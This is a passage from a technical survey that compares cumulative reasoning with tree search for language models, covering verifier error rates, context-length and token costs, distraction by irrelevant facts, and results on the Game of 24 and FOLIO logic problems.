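Liu and colleagues also tested eight reasoning models on 250 pairs of competition mathematics problems, though these experiments don't test the bounds. When the models attempted both problems of a pair in one response, they got both right 8.2% of the time on average. With 32 or 128 attempts per pair, at least one response got both right for 33.3% of the pairs. A response with only one right answer didn't count. If a model has a 50% chance on each problem and makes two attempts at the pair, at least one attempt gets both right 44% of the time. If it instead makes two attempts at each problem separately, it solves both 56% of the time.

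In another experiment, the program had the models solve the first problem several times, kept some of the answers, and then moved on to the second. For four DeepSeek models, average success on the second problem was:

| What the prompt included from the first problem | Second problem solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2% |
| The answer | 57.2% |
| The reasoning and the answer | 58.3% |

This is weaker evidence for reuse than it looks, because the two problems are unrelated. In one pair, the first is about the digits of a square number and the second is about the size of (√7 + √5)⁶, so the first answer can't help with the mathematics of the second. The prompt with the first answer also includes an instruction to think step by step, and the prompt with nothing from the first problem doesn't. This difference could explain much of the 21-point gap.

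The scores also don't show how harmful a wrong first answer is. They count a success whenever the model solves the second problem, even if the first answer was wrong. If no answer to the first problem met the selection rule, the program continued with answers that had failed the rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that showing a saving from reuse would require comparing methods at the same success rate on the whole task.

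In a test of retries on arithmetic, which used complete answers rather than checked steps, the smallest model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. It never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. Retrying helps only when the model has a realistic chance of getting the step right.

### How well models detect wrong steps

If α has to stay below 0.05%, current models are far from meeting that limit on hard mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models had written for recent olympiad-level problems. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong, including steps that relied on an earlier mistake. Of the 29 verifiers tested, GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, which is the average of its accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones.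 When it had to name the first wrong step in a solution, or say that there was none, the figure was 70.6%.

If GPT-5 were 86.5% accurate on both correct and incorrect steps, about 10% of the steps it accepted would be wrong, which is 200 times the limit for a reliable chain of 100 steps. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues define α only for steps that start from a correct state, and because easier problems would give a lower error rate. Neither difference is large enough to close the gap.

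Weaker verifiers pass nearly every step, so they rarely reject correct ones but catch almost no mistakes. Accepting false steps is the error that hurts accumulation most. One open model accepted a step that proved a claim for a single value and then asserted it in general. Another common error was accepting a proof by cases that left out a case.

Pandit and colleagues also compared two ways of using more computation for checking. Letting a verifier reason for longer helped substantially. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by the same model hardly helped, which suggests that the same mistakes tend to recur across checks. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had more success combining different prompts, which improved smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%. That was enough for a small open model to match Gemini 3.1 Pro.

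Newer models still accept many bad proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested models on 888 proofs of university-level and doctoral-level problems:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 would be a poor choice for checking what enters a shared store, since it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, although it was the least likely of the four models to reject a valid one. These results probably understate how well the models do on ordinary work, because Kong and colleagues deliberately selected proofs on which another model had given inconsistent verdicts. Judging a whole proof also differs from judging one step. For their own grading, they trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert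 annotations and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate runs. This method did substantially better than GPT-5.5.

Errors that look like normal mathematics are the most troublesome. In a small test in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an ordinary check caught the mistakes in eight of ten invalid proofs. The proofs that deceived models stated false facts from unfamiliar areas in a form that looked rigorous. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025), models had trouble locating the first mistake in a student's work even when they could see the reference solution. They did better when they first wrote a corrected version that stayed close to the student's approach.

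Breaking a proof into pieces may help a little to catch errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. On *Hard2Verify*, the method and the baseline found every error in about the same number of solutions, but the method did better on a second benchmark.

### Mistakes that harm steps that don't use them

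A false statement in the context can do damage even when no later step builds on it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

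Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the longer context. It fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. One explanation is that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

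Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Prompting models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

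By contrast, the Qwen3 models, which were trained to reason before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 in their reasoning mode even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the training rewards success at the task more than producing a likely continuation, and the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

The effect also depends on the difficulty of the step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models of the same family can keep a written counter that only goes up by one in tests where the running total fails. The paper attributes this difference to the running total requiring both a lookup and a two-digit addition each turn.

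These results suggest that the 82% in the example of 20 conclusions is optimistic for accumulation, at least for models that don't reason before they answer. The other 80 conclusions could include false ones that affect the model's work even if they aren't used as premises. But Sinha and colleagues tested a model's own past answers in a conversation, and none of these studies measured the effect of false entries in a list of accepted conclusions. In tree search, errors on other branches can't have this effect because the model never reads them.

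### A million steps without an error

Instead of accumulating conclusions, the system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* kept almost nothing. The system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

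Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt includes the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model writes the next move and the resulting position. The program repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and then uses the winning position for the next move. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

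pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any mistake in the whole run would be about 0.1%. Without voting, a flawless run would be practically impossible. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total computation grows in proportion to s ln s. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, with k = 3, and it made every move correctly.

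The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which was nearly true here. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong in both. There were exceptions in the full run, including one move that took 18 rounds of voting. The program also discarded responses that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

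*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes the result to taking tiny steps and voting on each one, which keeps errors from building up with depth. The short prompt probably helped too. It left out the history of the run, so an earlier mistake could affect a call only if it had won a vote.

The task also suits the method unusually well. The position contains everything the model needs for the next move, the prompt supplies the strategy, and each position has one correct answer, which makes votes easy to compare. In a logic problem, many different propositions may follow from the same premises, so ten good proposals could get one vote each. A program could instead have the model vote on whether a single proposition is correct, but a similar majority vote on olympiad steps barely helped in the tests by Pandit and colleagues.

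## What does carrying every conclusion cost in context?

Each conclusion added to the context makes later prompts longer, even if the conclusion is true. Longer prompts raise the price of a run and may also make the model's next step worse. A false conclusion can also mislead later steps.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose a problem takes 500 tokens and each conclusion or thought takes 50. A call that includes the problem and all m accepted conclusions has an input of 500 + 50m tokens, or 10,500 tokens after 200 conclusions. A tree-search call at depth 10 includes only the problem and the ten thoughts on its branch, so its input is 1,000 tokens regardless of how many other branches exist.

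If every call adds one accepted conclusion, K calls read a total of

500K + 50 · K(K − 1) / 2

For 200 calls, accumulation reads 100,000 + 995,000 = 1,095,000 tokens. A tree search that never goes deeper than ten steps reads at most 200,000. The gap widens with longer runs because the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. At 400 calls, accumulation reads about 4.2 million tokens and the tree search at most 400,000.

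These totals leave out instructions, worked examples, generated text and the calls that check or rate each step. They also assume that the verifier accepts every proposal. If it rejects half, the proposer reads each version of the store twice on average, which doubles the total to about 2.2 million.

The difference disappears in short runs. Over the first 21 calls, accumulation averages 1,000 input tokens per call, the same as a tree-search call at depth 10. Zhang and colleagues collected only two or four propositions in their main logic experiments, so they did not test a store of 200. They acknowledge that the context can grow and suggest that later systems could select only the most relevant earlier steps.

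### What caching saves

When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, a server can reuse the intermediate results it computed for that shared text, called the prefix. Each token's results depend on all the tokens before it, so reuse stops at the first token that differs.

Accumulation suits this well if the program puts the problem first and adds each new conclusion at the end. Every prompt is then the previous prompt plus 50 tokens. Tree search benefits too, because the path to a state's parent was already in an earlier prompt. Suppose the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens:

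| Method | Input tokens | Of which new | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 1,095,000 | 10,450 | about 119,000 |
| Tree search, depth 10 or less | at most 200,000 | 10,450 | at most about 29,000 |

Accumulation still costs about four times as much, but the difference has shrunk from 895,000 full-price tokens to about 90,000.

The saving depends on keeping the beginning of the prompt unchanged. If the program withdraws the 20th of 200 conclusions, the server has to reprocess the 180 after it, or 9,000 tokens. Cumulative Reasoning's random choice of premises also changes the text early in the prompt. Its proposer, verifier and reporter start from different instructions, so each would need its own cached copy unless the program moved the shared text to the front. Servers also delete cached results after a while, so a tree search that returns to an old branch may have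 to reprocess it.

Sending only selected conclusions costs hardly less than sending the whole store with caching. If each call received the problem and ten freshly chosen conclusions, the server could reuse the problem but would have to process the other 500 tokens as new. Over 200 calls, this would cost the equivalent of about 110,000 full-price tokens, not including the cost of making the selection. Accuracy is a better reason to select, since the model still reads every cached token.

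### The assumption that added facts never hurt

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem that accumulation is at least as likely to succeed as tree search on a two-step problem with only one correct path, assuming a nearly perfect verifier. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gets the first step right in one attempt, and p₂ the probability that it then gets the second step right.

Their Assumption 3.2 is that both probabilities are at least as high in Cumulative Reasoning as in Tree of Thoughts, and that they never fall as the store gains verified conclusions. Theorem 3.4 then ranks the methods by their probability of reaching the correct conclusion:

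P(separate chains with a vote) ≤ P(Tree of Thoughts) ≤ P(Cumulative Reasoning)

The proof allows n chains, or n attempts at each step for the other two methods. It goes as follows:

1. One chain gets both steps right with probability p₁p₂. A vote can succeed only if at least one chain is right, so its probability of success is at most 1 − (1 − p₁p₂)ⁿ.
2. Tree search gets n attempts at the first step, and the verifier picks out a correct one if there is any. It then gets n attempts at the second. Its probability of success is [1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] · [1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ].
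3. To show that the tree does at least as well, the two expressions can be expanded and rearranged. What remains to prove is (1 − p₁)ⁿ + (1 − p₂)ⁿ ≤ (1 − p₁p₂)ⁿ + [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]ⁿ. Without the exponents, both sides have the same sum, 2 − p₁ − p₂, but the two numbers on the right are further apart. Raising numbers to the nth power favors the more spread-out pair, so the inequality holds.
4. For Cumulative Reasoning, replace p₁ and p₂ in the tree's formula with its own probabilities. By Assumption 3.2 these are at least as high, so the result is too.

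Step 3 supports checking each step separately, for the same reason that two attempts at each of two problems beat two attempts at the whole pair. Step 4 adds no such argument. It only assumes that a model with more verified facts is at least as good at writing the next step, and doesn't use the shape of the graph or the possibility of combining results from different branches.

If the assumption fails, the ranking can reverse. With five attempts per step and p₁ = p₂ = 30%, the tree succeeds 69% of the time. Suppose accumulation has the same p₁, but the extra conclusions change p₂. Accumulation then succeeds 77% of the time if they raise p₂ to 40%, but only 56% if they lower it to 20%.

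The assumption is harder to defend in this setting because there is only one correct path, so the solution doesn't need any verified conclusion off that path. Zhang and colleagues concede that language models can be unpredictable and that refinement doesn't always help, but argue that a strong verifier reduces the problem. A verifier can filter out false statements, but true statements that are irrelevant would still pass.

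One of the paper's own experiments also raises doubts. On 534 FOLIO problems, GPT-3.5 scored 73.0% with the random choice of premises and 68.7% without it. The model may reason better from fewer premises, but varying the text between calls could also explain the gain. Without the verifier, the random choice no longer helped.

### Longer prompts

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the right information by inserting filler between the facts and the question in short problems. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

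They then prevented two small models from attending to the filler at all, so that only the distance between the facts and the question changed. Accuracy still fell. These are the results for grade-school mathematics and for adding three numbers from a list of 50:

| Model and task | No gap | Gap of 7,500 tokens | Gap of 15,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 86.1% | 82.8% | 81.8% |
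| Mistral, mathematics | 64.5% | 59.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama, adding three numbers | 97% | 62% | 73% |
| Mistral, adding three numbers | 66% | 55% | 47% |

The store of 200 conclusions falls between these lengths. Du and colleagues connect the losses to a bias in how models learn to handle positions during training. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy when the filler was blank space. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the three numbers without mistakes. On the mathematics questions, Gemini improved, while GPT-4o lost seven to nine points. So length alone can reduce accuracy, but how much varies greatly between models.

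### True facts that the solution doesn't need

Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, used 500 computer-generated word problems with added facts, which resemble a store of conclusions more closely than blank space does. For a question about how many cats Ryan has, the added facts might concern his other possessions or other people's cats. These facts were true within the problem and often led to further conclusions, but the answer didn't depend on any of them.

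To allow for length, they also wrote problems with the same number of facts in which every fact was needed:

| Model | Original problem | With three groups of unneeded facts | Same number of facts, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 41.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8% | 23.5% | 30.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 50.1% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 98.6% |

All four models did better when they had to use every fact than when they had to ignore some, even though using every fact takes more steps. The unneeded facts hurt performance more when they mentioned the same people or objects as the question. This counts against accumulation, since conclusions about one problem nearly always mention the same people and objects. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) had already reported that sentences on the same topic with overlapping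 names were generally the most distracting.

Accuracy also falls as the number of distractions grows. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, added between 1 and 15 irrelevant statements to word problems and counted a solution only if every step was correct. On problems that needed five steps, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. The accuracy of final answers fell less. A correct final answer may be enough in a single chain, but a program that stores every step needs the steps to be correct too.

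DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, lost less than two points in the tests by Opedal and colleagues. A more recent benchmark, from *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026), also suggests that the problem is smaller for some models. It gave sixteen open-weight models a chain of four if-then rules mixed with up to 128 unrelated ones. Only some models got worse, and only when there were many unrelated rules. But the unrelated rules shared no names with the chain, which made them easy to ignore. The right answer was also always "True", so a model could have scored 100% without following any rules.

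When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain, the models without reasoning training almost never gave the expected answer, "Indeterminate". The prompt didn't tell them to use that word for contradictions, so they are probably better at detecting contradictions than the scores suggest. The scores still cast doubt on whether a model will notice a contradiction in its store by itself.

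Two other results from 2026 show that irrelevant context still lowers models' performance. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam and found that adding an irrelevant passage reduced the share of explanations that matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%. That passage was deliberately misleading, though, and a leftover conclusion may be less so. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that irrelevant documents cut a model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%, and that training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%.

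Facts that the answer doesn't depend on can also help. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". If the prompt starts with "Computers are useful", the score for "Berlin" falls by 1.1, so its odds against a word whose score hasn't changed fall to about a third of what they were. If the prompt starts with "The capital of France is Paris", the score rises by 1.8, which makes those odds about six times as high. The sentence about France doesn't mention Germany, but it shows the model what kind of answer to give. A stored conclusion could similarly help by demonstrating a useful kind of step.

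Assumption 3.2 is therefore false as a general rule, because adding true facts can lower a model's chance of getting the next step right. The loss ranges from negligible to severe, depending on the model and the facts. None of these studies tested a growing store of conclusions the model had derived itself. They also don't show that accumulation does worse overall, since a store may contain the one result needed for the next step.

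### Scoring premises before using them

One remedy is to keep the store but show the model only part of it. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DetermLR*, replaced Cumulative Reasoning's random choice of premises with a deliberate one. Prompts to the language model do all the sorting, scoring and checking:

1. Sort the premises into determinate ones, which state simple facts that bear on the question, and indeterminate ones, such as rules with "if" or "or".
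2. Score each determinate premise for relevance to the question and take the highest as the main premise.
3. Score every other premise for how well it would combine with the main one, and keep those above a threshold.
4. Derive a new proposition from the main premise and the ones kept.
5. Check that the proposition follows logically, that it helps to answer the question, and that it isn't a paraphrase of something already known.
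6. If it passes all three checks, add it to the determinate premises. Either way, record the attempt and show the record to the model in later rounds.

In the puzzle about Rock, the main premise would be "Rock is an animal but not a mammal". Combined with the rules that monkeys are mammals and that animals are monkeys or birds, it gives "Rock is a bird". The rules about flying and wings can be left for a later round.

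Sun and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing it. With GPT-4, choosing premises at random instead of by score lowered accuracy by 4.7 to 6.9 points on four sets of logic problems and increased the number of steps. This is the most direct evidence here that choosing what to show the model matters, because both versions drew on the same kind of store.

Removing the memory of earlier attempts lowered accuracy more, by 7.8 to 14.5 points. The memory makes the prompt longer, so extra text can be worth including. But the memory contains both successful and failed derivations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the failures alone contribute.

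The scoring also takes time. Each step took 8.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 for Cumulative Reasoning. But the method needed about half as many steps, so it finished a problem in 62 seconds instead of 100.

Its weak point is the second check in step 5, which, like the critic in Diagram of Thought, can reject a true conclusion for seeming irrelevant. The rule "Whatever is not a mammal is not a monkey" is true and could help with Rock, but it might well fail the check because it mentions neither Rock nor wings. After a rejection, the record of the attempt remains, but the proposition doesn't join the premises the program can choose from. Keeping a list of failures also carries some risk, because Sinha and colleagues found that errors in a model's history can lead to more errors.

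### Retrieving what the next step needs

Retrieval avoids some of this risk, because a conclusion left out of one prompt stays in the store and can appear in the next. Du and colleagues tried a simple version in which the model first copies the relevant facts from a long prompt and then solves the problem in a new, short one. This works only if the model copies the right facts, but with about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, it raised Mistral's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%.

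This is harder in a proof, where the right facts depend on a solution that nobody has found yet. Most systems look for lemmas that resemble the current goal, but similar goals can have quite different proofs. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes ReCent-Prover, a system that has the model write a plan for the proof first. It compares this plan with plain-language descriptions of the available lemmas and puts the closest matches in the prompt. For each goal, the prompt also lists the steps that failed and why.

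ReCent-Prover proved 22.58% more theorems than the previous best system with the same number of model calls. It also has the model review its own risky steps, so retrieval accounts for an unknown part of the gain. A bad plan would lead the system to retrieve the wrong lemmas, and the model may then re-prove a result that is already in the library.

Selecting which facts to keep can also help symbolic solvers, because too many correct facts can hinder them. Satisfiability solvers delete learned clauses for this reason. The same problem arises in Dafny, a programming language in which a symbolic solver checks that code meets its specification. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes hiding definitions from the solver and moving parts of a proof into separate lemmas. All eleven recorded uses of this technique ended in a verified method, after other approaches had failed.

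### Keeping the statement without the proof

A program can also shorten the store by keeping each conclusion without the reasoning that proved it. If each 50-token conclusion came with 500 tokens of reasoning, the model would read 110,500 tokens in a call with 200 conclusions, instead of 10,500. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a system that leaves out proofs in this way in Lean. Once the checker has accepted a lemma, the system presents it to the model as an axiom, a statement the model can use without proof.

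Dropping a lemma's proof from the context is safe in Lean because rereading the proof wouldn't make the lemma any more certain. In ordinary language, a later call can't find a mistake in reasoning that has been dropped. The model also loses the method, which might work again on a similar lemma. For the next step, the loss may be small, since in experiments by Liu and colleagues the answer alone helped almost as much as the answer with its reasoning. The program can store the proofs and their dependencies outside the context, so it can still trace and withdraw a false conclusion.

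### Rewriting the state

The most drastic remedy is to replace the history with a restated problem. In *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Teng, Yu and colleagues (2025) have the model split a question into smaller ones and draw a DAG of their dependencies. The model answers those that depend on nothing else, then rewrites the rest as a shorter question that includes these answers as known facts. The next call receives only this question, which after a few steps of the Rock puzzle might be "Rock is a bird, all birds fly, and whatever flies has wings. Does Rock have wings?"

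*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu et al., 2025) trains a model to do something similar when it searches for information over many turns. At each turn, the model writes a new summary that combines the old one with what it just found, and the program removes the earlier text. The training rewards correct final answers, so the model has to learn which details it will need. On tasks with sixteen questions, the 7-billion-parameter model did 3.5 times as well as a model twice its size without this training, and used 3.7 times less memory. The comparison includes the effect of training, so it doesn't measure the effect of the summaries alone.

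Rewriting the state at each step keeps the prompt short but makes the model generate more tokens. Over 200 steps, rewriting a 500-token state would generate 100,000 tokens, while appending a 50-token conclusion at each step would generate 10,000. Providers usually charge more for generated tokens than for input, and the server can't reuse a cached prefix when the text has changed from the start.

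Each rewrite can also lose information. If the model turns "every animal is a monkey or a bird" into "every animal is a bird", or leaves out a condition that seems unimportant, later calls have no earlier version to compare it with. To catch these errors, the verifier would have to compare the whole new state with the old one, not just check the latest conclusion.

A prompt in *h1* (2026), a system for proving theorems in Lean, shows that this happens in practice. Between attempts, a model rewrites the notes that the prover receives next. The model's prompt includes an instruction to name every lemma already proved, and a warning that the prover "routinely loses proved helper lemmas". A program can guard against this loss by keeping the accepted lemmas in a file that the model cannot rewrite, and adding them back to the prover's prompt when a step needs them.

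## Does accumulation beat tree search on reasoning benchmarks?

Accumulation beat tree search by a wide margin in the Game of 24, did about equally well in one set of logic tests and did clearly worse in another. The comparisons all used models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They still give some idea of which parts of each method helped, although no comparison gave both methods the same number of tokens.

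### 98% against 74% in the Game of 24

Zhang and colleagues ran Cumulative Reasoning with GPT-4 on the same 100 puzzles that Yao and colleagues used for Tree of Thoughts. For these puzzles, the program keeps a set of reachable states and adds at most one per iteration, for up to 50 iterations. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid "forbidden steps", presumably ones the model has already tried.

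| Method | Puzzles solved | Visited states per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 5 | 74% | 61.72 |
| Cumulative Reasoning, 1 branch | 84% | 11.68 |
| Cumulative Reasoning, 2 branches | 94% | 13.70 |
| Cumulative Reasoning, 3 branches | 97% | 14.25 |
| Cumulative Reasoning, 4 branches | 97% | 14.77 |
| Cumulative Reasoning, 5 branches | 98% | 14.86 |

Each "branch" in Cumulative Reasoning is a complete, separate search, whereas a breadth of 5 in Tree of Thoughts means one search keeps five states at each level. Cumulative Reasoning's 98% therefore includes the benefit of up to five attempts. If Tree of Thoughts had a second attempt at every puzzle and its failures were independent, it would solve 1 − 0.26² ≈ 93% of them.

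The 24-point gap is too large to be luck, because its standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is under five points. The ten-point lead of a single branch is less certain, because its standard error is nearly six points.

But the gap doesn't measure the reuse of facts, because the set holds alternative positions in the game. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, it might contain these three states after two iterations:

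- 4, 9, 10, 13 (the start)
- 4, 4, 10 (after 13 − 9 = 4)
- 6, 9, 13 (after 10 − 4 = 6)

Multiplying the results of the two subtractions solves the puzzle, since 6 × 4 = 24. But the next call to the model includes only one of these states, so the model can't combine the two results. If the program picks 6, 9, 13, the model has to work out 13 − 9 again, as in a tree search.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether splitting the puzzle into stages helps. In 1,000 attempts at 2, 7, 12 and 13, the model solved the whole puzzle 3.0% of the time. It got the first step right 62.3% of the time and solved the remaining three-number puzzle 8.0% of the time, which gives a 5.0% chance of doing both. The benefit is larger if a program can check the first step before the model moves on. The model would then solve the puzzle 57% of the time with ten attempts at each stage, compared with 26% with ten attempts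 at the whole puzzle. This is a good argument for checking partial work, which tree search also does.

### What "visited states" leaves out

Cumulative Reasoning visited about a quarter as many states as Tree of Thoughts, but it didn't necessarily use a quarter of the computation. Each state it accepts takes three calls: one to propose a step, one to check the arithmetic and one to judge whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. With a final call to write the answer, its 14.86 states take about 46 calls.

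Tree of Thoughts needs about 62 requests to rate its states, if each request returns all three ratings. The walk-through of 4, 9, 10 and 13 above needed another 11 requests for next steps and one for the answer, for a total of about 74. The ratio of requests is then 1.6 to 1, compared with about 4 to 1 for visited states.

Even this estimate leaves out the proposals that Cumulative Reasoning rejects. If it rejected as many proposals as it accepted, it could need up to 90 calls. None of these counts includes prompt length.

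The counts for several branches are also puzzling. A solution takes three new states, so five parallel searches would usually visit at least 15 states before one of them finished, but the reported average is 14.86. The figures make more sense if the program starts another branch only when the earlier ones have failed. Going from one branch to two adds 202 states over the 100 puzzles, or about 13 for each of the 16 puzzles the first branch didn't solve.

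### How far guessing gets

The Game of 24 is small enough for an ordinary program to solve by trying every sequence of steps. Four numbers form six pairs, and there are six ways to combine each pair, counting both orders for subtraction and division. That makes 36 possible first steps, each followed by 18 possible second steps and then 6 third steps, or 3,888 sequences in all. So a complicated method should at least do better than repeated guessing.

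Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran this control in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 for complete answers without intermediate work, and an ordinary program checked whether each answer used the right numbers and came to 24. GPT-4 solved 5% of the same 100 puzzles with one guess, 28% with 15 guesses, 42% with 25, and 70% with 150.

They chose 150 because, at the prices Yao and colleagues reported, generating 150 chains of thought costs about as much as running Tree of Thoughts once. The guesses probably cost less, since a bare answer is shorter than a chain of thought. The four-point difference from Tree of Thoughts' 74% could easily be due to chance. So when a program can check answers exactly, most of what Tree of Thoughts achieved in this game was also possible without a tree.

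The control is a weaker challenge to Cumulative Reasoning's 98%. But Zhang and colleagues reported states rather than tokens, so it's unclear how many guesses would use as many tokens as their method.

Stechly and colleagues think the rest of Tree of Thoughts' advantage probably comes from asking the model only for easy intermediate steps and having an ordinary search algorithm combine them. They doubt this would work beyond very simple problems.

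### Models that check their own answers

Guessing would not have succeeded without the exact check. In their main experiment, Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge its own answers. When it rejected an answer, it received its earlier attempts and criticisms and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. They also tested graph coloring, where connected points must have different colors, and Blocksworld, where the model plans how to stack blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised.

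| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker names the first error | Exact checker, 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 did worse when it checked itself than when it gave a single answer. In graph coloring it rejected 96% of the valid solutions. In the Game of 24 it correctly judged about 96% of random expressions, but only 71% of its own answers. If that 71% applied equally to its right and wrong answers, and 5% of its answers were right, about nine in ten of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

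Detailed feedback helped much less than an exact check. In the Game of 24, the model scored 36% when told only that its answer was wrong and 38% when also told what was wrong. Fresh guesses without feedback did better than either on three of the tasks, although they had 25 attempts rather than 15.

Having GPT-4 reason step by step before its verdict raised its accuracy as a judge in the Game of 24 from 87% to 99%, and raised the score for the whole process from 3% to 32%. But the checks needed 17 times as many output tokens, and the same change didn't help with graph coloring.

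Cumulative Reasoning avoids some of this problem because its verifier checks one operation at a time. Checking whether 13 − 9 = 4 is easier than checking whether a whole expression makes 24 and uses each number once. The verifier also judges whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, which is harder, but a program can check the final answer exactly.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 also judged its own answers to other questions poorly. When asked to say yes or no to whether an answer was correct, it accepted 84% of its wrong answers in grade-school mathematics and 54% in competition mathematics.

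They also ran Tree of Thoughts on the 100 Game of 24 puzzles and solved 76%, similar to Yao and colleagues' score. Their runs cost $1.60 per puzzle, more than twice the original 74 cents, so 150 guesses may have cost much less than a tree search. The score dropped steeply when the ratings were random. With GPT-3.5 as a cheaper evaluator, the search still solved 72% of the puzzles, and the cost fell to 34 cents per puzzle.

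With GPT-4, tree search also did much better than self-consistency on the same budget, but with GPT-3.5 it did considerably worse. The GPT-4 result fits those of Stechly and colleagues, because a majority vote fails when the right answer is rare, while an exact check needs it to appear only once.

### The original logic and mathematics results

Zhang and colleagues didn't include tree search in their other main experiments. They compared Cumulative Reasoning with direct answers, chains of thought and self-consistency on 534 FOLIO problems written from Wikipedia pages, which they call FOLIO-wiki.

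| Method, with GPT-4 | All 534 problems | 460 problems after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80.52% | 89.57% |
| One chain of thought | 84.46% | 95.00% |
| Self-consistency, 16 chains | 85.02% | 96.09% |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 87.45% | 98.04% |

The smaller set leaves out 74 problems considered faulty, including 24 with wrong answers in the answer key. Removing them raised all the methods' scores by similar amounts. On the remaining problems, Cumulative Reasoning made 9 mistakes and self-consistency made 18, but with so few mistakes the difference could be chance. The lead on the full set is only slightly larger than its standard error.

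These runs generated just two propositions per problem, so there was little opportunity for conclusions to build on each other. They mainly show that it helps to derive and check two useful statements before answering. On questions about tables, where the program collected four propositions, the gain was larger. LLaMA-65B, an open model, scored 72.5% with Cumulative Reasoning and 61.7% with self-consistency. (The paper's text gives this gain as 12.8 points, but according to its own table that is the gain over direct answers.)

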